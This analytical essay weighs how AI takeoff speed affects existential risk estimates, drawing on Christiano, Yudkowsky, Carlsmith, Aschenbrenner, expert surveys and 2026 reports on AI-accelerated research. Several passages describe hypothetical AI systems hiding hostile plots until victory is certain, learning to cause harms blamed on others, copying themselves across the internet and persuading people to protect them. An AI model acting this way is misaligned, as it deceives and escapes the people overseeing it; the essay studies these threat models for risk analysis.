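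He then conceded that he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, when machines drive progress too fast for people to follow. This bears directly on the argument from speed of onset. The story about measurement covered "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom", but to an onlooker "that period could be pretty brief". He wrote that if a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around the sun, exists in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He guessed that an open takeover by robots might follow after about a year.

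Someone who reads only the post could easily imagine a decline lasting generations, since it calls the catastrophe "slow-rolling" and ends the story about measurement with humanity spreading through the stars. Christiano said that ending was the most misleading part. He had in mind a timescale much closer to two years than to the half-century that makes climate change seem manageable.

Shulman doubted that this intermediate period would last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they had lost the power to undo those harms, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one lasting mixed outcome, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own, but he expected one extreme or the other.

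His optimistic branch works only if people can trust the help they get. Another commenter, SoerenMind, argued that a system with slightly wrong goals might also pursue the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could rely on its solutions if they could check them, but then supervising AI would already be fairly easy.

If Shulman is right, the drift is unlikely to last decades. Society would not have a long time to respond, but partway through the drift it might have a powerful means of recovery, which it would have to use quickly.

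### Could the danger stay hidden?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, thinks that a slow danger could be invisible until it was decisive. In written discussions in 2021, he imagined an AI that conceals every hostile act while it raises its chance of victory from 90 percent to 99 percent and then higher. It loses almost nothing by waiting. Humans see nothing unusual until everyone dies within a few seconds. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until then, because regulation would keep AI out of many industries and laboratory prototypes would be far ahead of anything on sale.

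Christiano expects weaker systems to give people practice with smaller versions of the problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that can hide only 95 percent of a plot has good reason to wait until it can hide all of it. A small improvement in ability could therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour, with no smaller attack beforehand for people to learn from.

The usual answer is that a gradual takeoff produces visible failures first, because systems will attempt things before they are good at them. Christiano told Shulman that most plausible ways for an AI to corrupt the sensors people rely on would pass through stages with "hints of corruption", which a weaker AI could recognise and training could penalise. Donald Hobson, commenting on the same post, gave the example of an AI that runs a city's traffic lights and learns by trial and error. It would have to cause several crashes that were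 clearly its fault before it learned to cause only crashes that people would blame on someone else. By then its operators would probably have switched it off.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought there was a better than even chance that an AI would plot openly before it realised it should hide. But he expected its operators to train away the visible plotting and congratulate themselves when it stopped, even though the AI might only have learned to conceal it. He also doubted that a disaster would prompt governments to take useful action. Covid-19 had by then killed about 600,000 Americans, and he thought American institutions had changed very little in response.

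Hobson's example works for systems that learn only from their own mistakes. It is much less reassuring about a system that can predict how people will react, because such a system could learn the same lesson without causing the first crash. There is a good case that early failures will be visible, but failures may stop being visible just as systems become capable of irreversible harm. Christiano's worry about missing medium-sized warnings leads to much the same conclusion. He and Yudkowsky disagree a great deal about the speed of takeoff, but less about whether fixing the visible symptoms would remove the cause.

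### The pace of AI research in late 2026

In the 2021 discussions, Christiano also roughly described how takeoff would accelerate. Once AI had doubled the speed of the entire field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the infinite series of doublings would finish within a year.

By late 2026, at least one company seemed to be near the start of such a series. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on the work, examined internal data on released and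 unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from other companies. AI is also easiest to train and score on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating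 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why a doubling implies a much larger change inside the company. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the two matter equally:

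rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, doubling the rate requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra thinks the present figure may be around ten, because the easiest discoveries are made first and a faster pace uses them up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra stresses that her labour estimate is uncertain, and the extrapolation also assumes that no new bottleneck appears. METR found no such bottleneck, but its published report omits the analysis of several possible ones.

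Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration on one leading indicator from figures in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

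In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the company took nearly four months to say it had met the threshold. That delay would be trivial on the timescale of climate change, but it would be a third of a one-year window.

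*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately tested one part of research ability, how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Models and 24 human experts worked on the same eight research problems, while a fixed coding program carried out everyone's experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's results while using computing time 2.3 times more efficiently (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

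In the same experiment, however, the quality of the models' final results, ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. Models were reaching a given standard much sooner, but the best standard they could reach was rising at the old rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which may make the models look more capable than they are. When they put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call this substitution naive.

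A date that early would probably make Christiano's slow takeoff a fast one by his own test. World output still grows by roughly 3 percent a year. If it first doubled within a single year in 2029, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had also doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. After two years of 3 percent growth, that would require growth of about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. The takeoff could therefore count as fast even if AI improved smoothly, because the economy would have too little time to reflect the improvement.

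### The four questions for Christiano's stories

Some of the harm would be visible early but hard to interpret. In the story about measurement, official figures improve while the things they are supposed to measure get worse. In the story about influence, people see small failures, but fixing them makes the remaining danger look smaller than it is. Climate scientists, by contrast, can track warming with independent instruments.

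No one has a remedy for slow AI catastrophe comparable to giving up carbon for climate change. Christiano thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, but that is a forecast about future research. Society could reduce its dependence on automated systems without any new discovery, but he thought this might be very expensive, and a country that did it alone would fall behind its rivals.

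People become less able to act as the harm grows, which is the largest difference from climate change. In Christiano's stories, they gradually hand over to AI the reasoning, policing and administration they would use to respond. Trustworthy AI would offset some of this loss, and Shah and Shulman both expected it to help. How much it helps depends on whether people can tell which systems to trust.

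Acting late would probably fail in both stories. Christiano saw no opportunity to correct course after a correlated breakdown. In the story about measurement, people can in principle replace a bad proxy at any time, but he later wrote that he saw power-seeking by misaligned AI as the main way the harms in that story become permanent. People could then keep choosing better measures for years after AI systems had stopped responding to them.

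## How far published AI risk estimates depend on fast takeoff

Christiano's stories describe how a slow takeoff could end badly but don't include an estimate of how likely that is. Many researchers have estimated the risk from AI, and most of their estimates do not assume a fast takeoff. But very few have published a separate estimate for a slow takeoff, which is what anyone judging how much a slow onset lowers the risk needs most.

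### The 2020 survey of scenarios

The main attempt to divide the risk among scenarios is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it.

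In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more came from Christiano's stories about influence and measurement. The remaining two were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other". The means, which unlike the medians must add up to 100 percent, were between 15 and 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other". Only the description of "Superintelligence" required events to move quickly, so respondents on average gave about a sixth of the probability to an explicitly fast catastrophe. The share that depends on fast takeoff could be larger, since a fast takeoff might also start a war or give someone a terrible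 weapon.

Respondents disagreed a lot despite those similar averages. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 percent, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about a fair die).

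About 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since they began working in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may have decided that another scenario would happen first, so the drop does not mean that they had come to think AI less dangerous. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a separate 2021 survey of researchers, noted that its estimates of total risk were well above Ord's, though Ord had considered only the next hundred years.

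The 2020 survey has serious flaws. It counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, that includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The scenarios also overlapped, and at least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the named ones. Clarke and colleagues said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

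### Why subtracting the fast scenarios gives the wrong answer

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not give the risk under slow takeoff. To see why, suppose that there is a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff, which would carry a 30 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and an 80 percent chance of a slow takeoff, which would carry a 5 percent risk. These numbers are invented. The total risk is:

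0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

Fast takeoff accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points. For someone who became certain that takeoff would be slow, the risk would be 5 percent, which is 4 percent divided by the 80 percent chance of a slow takeoff. Simply subtracting the 6 points would understate the risk, because the remaining 4 percent is the chance that takeoff is slow *and* ends in catastrophe.

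The error is small in this example only because a slow takeoff was already likely. In every row of the next table, the total risk is 10 percent and fast takeoff accounts for 60 percent of that risk.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if takeoff is fast | Risk if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 20% |

So two people can agree about the total risk, and about how much of it comes from fast takeoff, and still differ fourfold about the danger of a slow one. The general formula, in which the vertical bar means "given", is:

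P(catastrophe | slow) = P(catastrophe) × P(slow | catastrophe) / P(slow)

The 2020 survey gives a rough estimate of only one of the three terms on the right, the probability that takeoff was slow given that a catastrophe has happened. Suppose the fast share of catastrophes is 17 percent, close to the survey's average for "Superintelligence", while the total risk is 10 percent and the chance of fast takeoff is 20 percent. The risk under slow takeoff is then 10.4 percent, slightly higher than the total. This figure is not a reliable estimate, because some of the other scenarios could also follow a fast takeoff. But anyone who wants to use the survey to justify a large discount for slow onset needs another source for the other two terms.

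### Carlsmith's six premises

Some older arguments for AI risk depended on fast takeoff. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith summarised the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a series of claims: superintelligence will arrive eventually, a fast takeoff is plausible, a fast takeoff would probably give one system a decisive advantage, and that system would be hard to align. The later claims rely on the earlier ones, so the argument fails for anyone who rejects fast takeoff.

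Later versions of the case for AI existential risk include more than one route to catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two, either of which would be enough: a rapid route, in which superhuman AI destroys humanity through powerful technology or an intelligence explosion, and a gradual one, in which it accumulates power and resources until it controls the future. Andrew Critch's estimate, for example, rests heavily on slow competition among automated companies. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes speed from continuity, since progress can be very fast without any sudden jump.

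Carlsmith (2022) made his risk estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* without assuming any kind of takeoff. He noted that people use the word for at least five things: very rapid progress, progress much faster than past trends would predict, progress that leaves one group far ahead of everyone else, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He thought each could make an important difference.

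His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Dependence on takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Very little; it concerns the date |
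| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Very little |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Some |
| Flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some, in both directions |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | A great deal |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very little |

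Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises gives about 5 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises, and by 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

He did not say how much each premise depends on speed, but it is fairly clear from his reasons for them. The incentives are profit, military advantage and useful inventions, which would tempt people whether takeoff was fast or slow. A slower takeoff would give researchers longer to solve alignment. But it could also give more companies and countries, some of them careless, time to build dangerous systems, so it would not clearly make a trillion-dollar failure less likely.

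Takeoff speed mainly affects whether people can correct a failure before it grows into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith argued that rapid progress makes correction harder because it leaves less time to learn from failures, causes more general upheaval, and turns a lead of a few months into a much larger advantage in ability. All three effects would be weaker under slow takeoff, though he thought society might still watch the failures get worse without fixing their cause.

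A rough calculation suggests how much a slow takeoff might lower Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate. His five premises other than disempowerment multiply to 12.8 percent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of fast takeoff, and that it would make disempowerment certain once the preceding premises were true. To keep Carlsmith's average of 40 percent for disempowerment, its chance under slow takeoff would have to be 25 percent, which makes the total risk under slow takeoff 3.2 percent. Even under that extreme assumption, the risk falls by less than half. With a 40 percent chance of fast takeoff, however, the same assumption would reduce the risk under slow takeoff to zero.

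Carlsmith also used climate change to make a point nearly opposite to the argument from speed of onset, that warnings are sometimes not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledged that people might respond faster to harm from AI, because it might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. But the slow response to climate change has not brought humanity close to extinction.

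A commenter on the draft argued that its 5 percent estimate implied 95 percent confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. The commenter thought this was far too confident and suspected that splitting the argument into many steps had lowered the estimate. Carlsmith replied that his premises covered most of the risk he saw and that his numbers were tentative. His own range, 0.1 to 40 percent, is far wider than any difference that takeoff speed makes in the calculation above.

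### Aschenbrenner's objection

Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought it depended on takeoff speed more than Carlsmith had admitted. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he argued that the catastrophe would require either "foom" (an intelligence explosion) or many AI systems coordinating to deceive people for years. Without one of these, he expected people to correct the failures. His exchange with Carlsmith touches on each of the four questions.

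Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner both expected some harm to be visible early. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate for a failure causing a trillion dollars in damage, and compared the likely damage with that of climate change. He could imagine people gradually giving AI control of their armies and discovering ten years later that it had been deceiving them. But for that to happen, the AI would have to look harmless throughout testing and years of use, and rival countries would have to trust the same or very similar systems. If there were many different systems, he thought some would fail early or turn against the others, and people would notice.

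Carlsmith replied that the systems would not need a joint plan. If nobody knew how to align advanced AI, everyone who built it would build misaligned systems, and each system might deceive people for its own reasons. Systems could also take power that nobody had given them. One that copied itself across the internet and quietly made money might remain an unsolved problem, like many others in the world.

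Neither Aschenbrenner nor Carlsmith thought a remedy was ready. Aschenbrenner hoped that a frightening incident would lead to a moratorium, during which people could use safer, narrower AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith agreed that earlier systems might help solve the problem, but he doubted that the world would agree on a moratorium. The incident would have to be frightening enough to stop a hugely profitable industry everywhere, but the AI would still have to fail, and there might not be many incidents that meet both conditions.

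Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed most about whether people would keep the ability to respond. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the world already contains powerful agents with bad or self-interested goals, including governments and large companies, and that competition keeps them in check. He added that people would also have many narrow AI systems to help them. Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems helps people only if people, with the tools they can trust, are still serious competitors. He compared their position to that of chimpanzees, who have gained no power from the fact that humans compete fiercely with one another and no single human rules the world.

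For late action, Aschenbrenner proposed using navies to stop shipments of computer chips and firing missiles to destroy data centres. Carlsmith thought that advanced AI might not need a large share of the world's computing power once trained, because training a system takes far more than running it. The AI could also hide, or persuade some people to protect it.

Carlsmith gives a convincing reason why many AI systems could fail together without conspiring, and so why the danger does not require "foom". Aschenbrenner's stronger point is that systems with a shared flaw would not necessarily win together. Getting from many misaligned systems to the permanent defeat of everyone who opposes them is a large step, and a slow takeoff would give people more chances to prevent that defeat.

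Aschenbrenner put the total risk at about 0.5 percent, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. Much of the gap comes from disagreements unrelated to takeoff. He gave only a 25 percent chance that people could build the relevant systems by 2070, against Carlsmith's 65 percent, which lowers the estimate by a factor of 2.6. He lowered the chance of disempowerment from 40 to 20 percent. He also lowered the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe from 95 to 50 percent, partly because he thought AI might have better values than people.

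The pace of AI research in late 2026 makes Aschenbrenner's doubts that the relevant systems will be possible by 2070 look much weaker. If that were certain, Carlsmith's original numbers would give a risk of 7.9 percent and Aschenbrenner's 2.1 percent. Their disagreement about correction would account for a factor of two in the remaining gap.

### Ord's one in ten and Christiano's 46 percent

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated about a 1 in 10 chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, but he did not split the estimate by takeoff speed. The same figure would result from a 20 percent chance of a fast takeoff that carried a 50 percent risk, with no risk otherwise, or from a slow takeoff that was certain to happen and carried a 10 percent risk.

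The possibility that AI arrives late lowers Ord's estimate more clearly than takeoff speed does. The commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that Ord saw a substantial chance that the most capable AI would arrive after the hundred years his estimate covers. If that chance were 50%, a 1 in 10 risk for the whole period would imply a 1 in 5 risk if the AI arrived within it.

Christiano published a more detailed set of numbers in 2023. He warned readers that he gave different answers on different days and that they should treat each number as having half a significant figure.

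| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

By "powerful" he meant good enough to make human labour obsolete. The 22 percent for takeover consists of 15 percent for AI that people build and 7 percent for later systems that AI builds. The 20 percent for mass death consists of 11 percent from takeover and 9 percent from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He reached 46 percent by adding the 22 percent for takeover, the 9 percent for mass death from other causes, and 15 percent for ways people could ruin the future without takeover or mass death, such as driving themselves mad, making unwise commitments or creating a permanent dystopia.

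None of these figures is a probability of extinction. "Most humans die" means more than half do, and Christiano thought that many people might survive a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his 46 percent under estimates of extinction risk, alongside numbers from people who may have had quite different outcomes in mind. The 46 percent is for a ruined future, so it isn't comparable with 80,000 Hours' figure for direct extinction from climate change.

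Christiano expected a slow takeoff by his own economic test, so his figures probably do not depend on a fast one, but they do depend on rapid change. He expected nearly all of the takeover risk to fall within ten years of powerful AI. Another 24 of the 46 points come from war, terrorism and bad decisions, largely during a period of accelerated technological change. Evidence that this period would last a century might lower his estimate a good deal, but evidence that it would last five years rather than five weeks should matter much less, because he already expected it to last roughly that long.

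Christiano's numbers also include the response he expected people to make. He guessed that AI built by humans would have about a 50 percent chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15 percent given realistic efforts. In the formula that multiplies the chance that a danger arises by the chance that the response fails, those guesses put the second chance at about 30 percent. That figure is very rough, because he said that "no effort" was hard to define. But reducing his 15 percent again because people would have time to respond would count some of the same response twice.

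### What the expert surveys measured

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI, which allows for a slow takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent. These averages do not show whether people who expected a slower takeoff also expected less danger.

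Later surveys reached many more people, but most left speed out of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered one question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. The audience at a Harvard University event about existential risk gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question before the event started, but people who attend such an event are not a typical sample.

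Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took existential risk as their starting point. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still worth finding out whether most researchers considered the risk a concern. Her answer is reasonable, but van Erven's complaint is decisive for questions about takeoff, because without a mechanism or a timescale nobody can work out how much of the 5 percent estimate depends on fast takeoff.

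People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a private summit in 2026. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 had a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, and ranged from 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought that full extinction would be fairly hard to cause. A commenter objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle.

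Respondents who expected AI to replace most human work sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected date accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. The survey had no question about how long takeoff would last, and takeoff could be slow even if AI arrives early.

The most direct recent evidence about pace comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. Panel members gave separate answers for a slow-progress future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress future, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

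| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasters' explanations closely resemble the argument from speed of onset. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether early disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. Going by the median answers, slow progress makes such a catastrophe by 2100 five times less likely, but still leaves a 1 in 50 chance of more than 800 million deaths.

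These figures compare slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, not slow and fast takeoff. AI that was only a useful assistant in 2030 could still take off within weeks in 2060, and the 2 percent includes that possibility. Part of the fivefold difference also comes from the date, since rapid progress by 2030 would leave seventy more years of this century in which very capable AI could do harm. The figures also include a disaster that killed 10 percent of people, which would fall far short of extinction, but exclude a permanent loss of control in which nobody died.

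Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains in its discussion why the two columns should not be combined using the 23 percent that the institute published for rapid progress by 2030. That figure is the share of the panel that the experts expected to choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world in 2030, which can differ from the probability of that scenario. If everyone was 80 percent sure of slow progress, for example, the most likely result would be that almost nobody chose "rapid".

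The main estimates therefore cover several outcomes, and only one of them separates faster from slower progress.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 22% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
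| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### Sceptics who expect gradual progress

People who think the risk is low sometimes give slow progress as their reason, but less often than the debate about takeoff might suggest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models divided each guest's reasoning into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find the claims on which they disagreed. Two human reviewers fully accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments.

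Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Of the underlying disputes, 40 percent were about cause and effect, 26 percent about what will happen, and only 11 percent about values. An earlier project brought together two groups of forecasters, with median risk estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent, and also found that they disagreed mainly about how the world works.

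Koçak and colleagues found 21 optimistic arguments about how quickly decisive AI abilities could emerge. Ten were that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, a claim about when or whether the danger will arrive. Only four came close to the argument from speed of onset. Two were that developers would add safeguards as they improved AI step by step, and two were that building the necessary computing infrastructure would take years, so society would have time to notice early signs and respond.

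Some of the others described limits on the harm. One guest argued that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI. Another argued that AI would depend on human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, it would stop working while some people were still alive. If they are right, these limits would hold even in a fast takeoff. A larger group of 29 optimistic arguments concerned whether people can design AI with safe motives and keep it under control.

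The pessimists offered 35 arguments about speed, and many did not depend on a fast takeoff. Eleven said that technology was advancing faster than human wisdom and oversight, and nine said that safety and regulation were falling behind. Both claims compare the pace of AI with the pace of the response, so they would hold even in a twenty-year takeoff if governments needed thirty years to respond. The counts cover only the arguments guests chose to make on one podcast, so they are a poor guide to how common the views are among researchers. Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether the arguments were sound.

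They compare two guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks the risks are manageable. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. In this comparison, one of the two men's basic disagreements is whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and resolving it would also resolve four others.

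Even if progress were gradual, LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block hostile AI much as spam filters block unwanted email, with attackers and defenders continually adapting to each other. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from an ordinary security failure and try again, but not from an existential catastrophe. Gradual progress would give LeCun's defenders more time to prepare, but they still might not be able to undo a failure.

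## Forecasters who expect the danger later than 2100

Several estimates of AI risk cover only the years to 2100, so a low figure can come from someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or from someone who expects one later. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small study that partly separates the two views.

### Eight weeks of argument

The study grew out of a forecasting tournament that the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability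 forecasts of existential risk*.

Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the institute expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups does not show how common either view is.

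Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had paired meetings every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would.

Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition would exclude a permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy.

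| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of the change. Three of the six cited the unexpectedly serious response from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another went from 65 to 55 percent partly because an AI takeover might not kill everyone, a reason that lowers the risk only as the study defined it.

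Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) describe their *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

### Questions that 2030 could settle

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen then follows:

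P(catastrophe | no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe | event)] / [1 − P(event)]

The crux that most narrowed the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance by the end of 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent.

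Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent. A positive finding would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5 percent and barely change Blake's, so they would disagree more. Without one, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent. On average, learning the answer would reduce their 22.7-point disagreement by only about 1.2 points.

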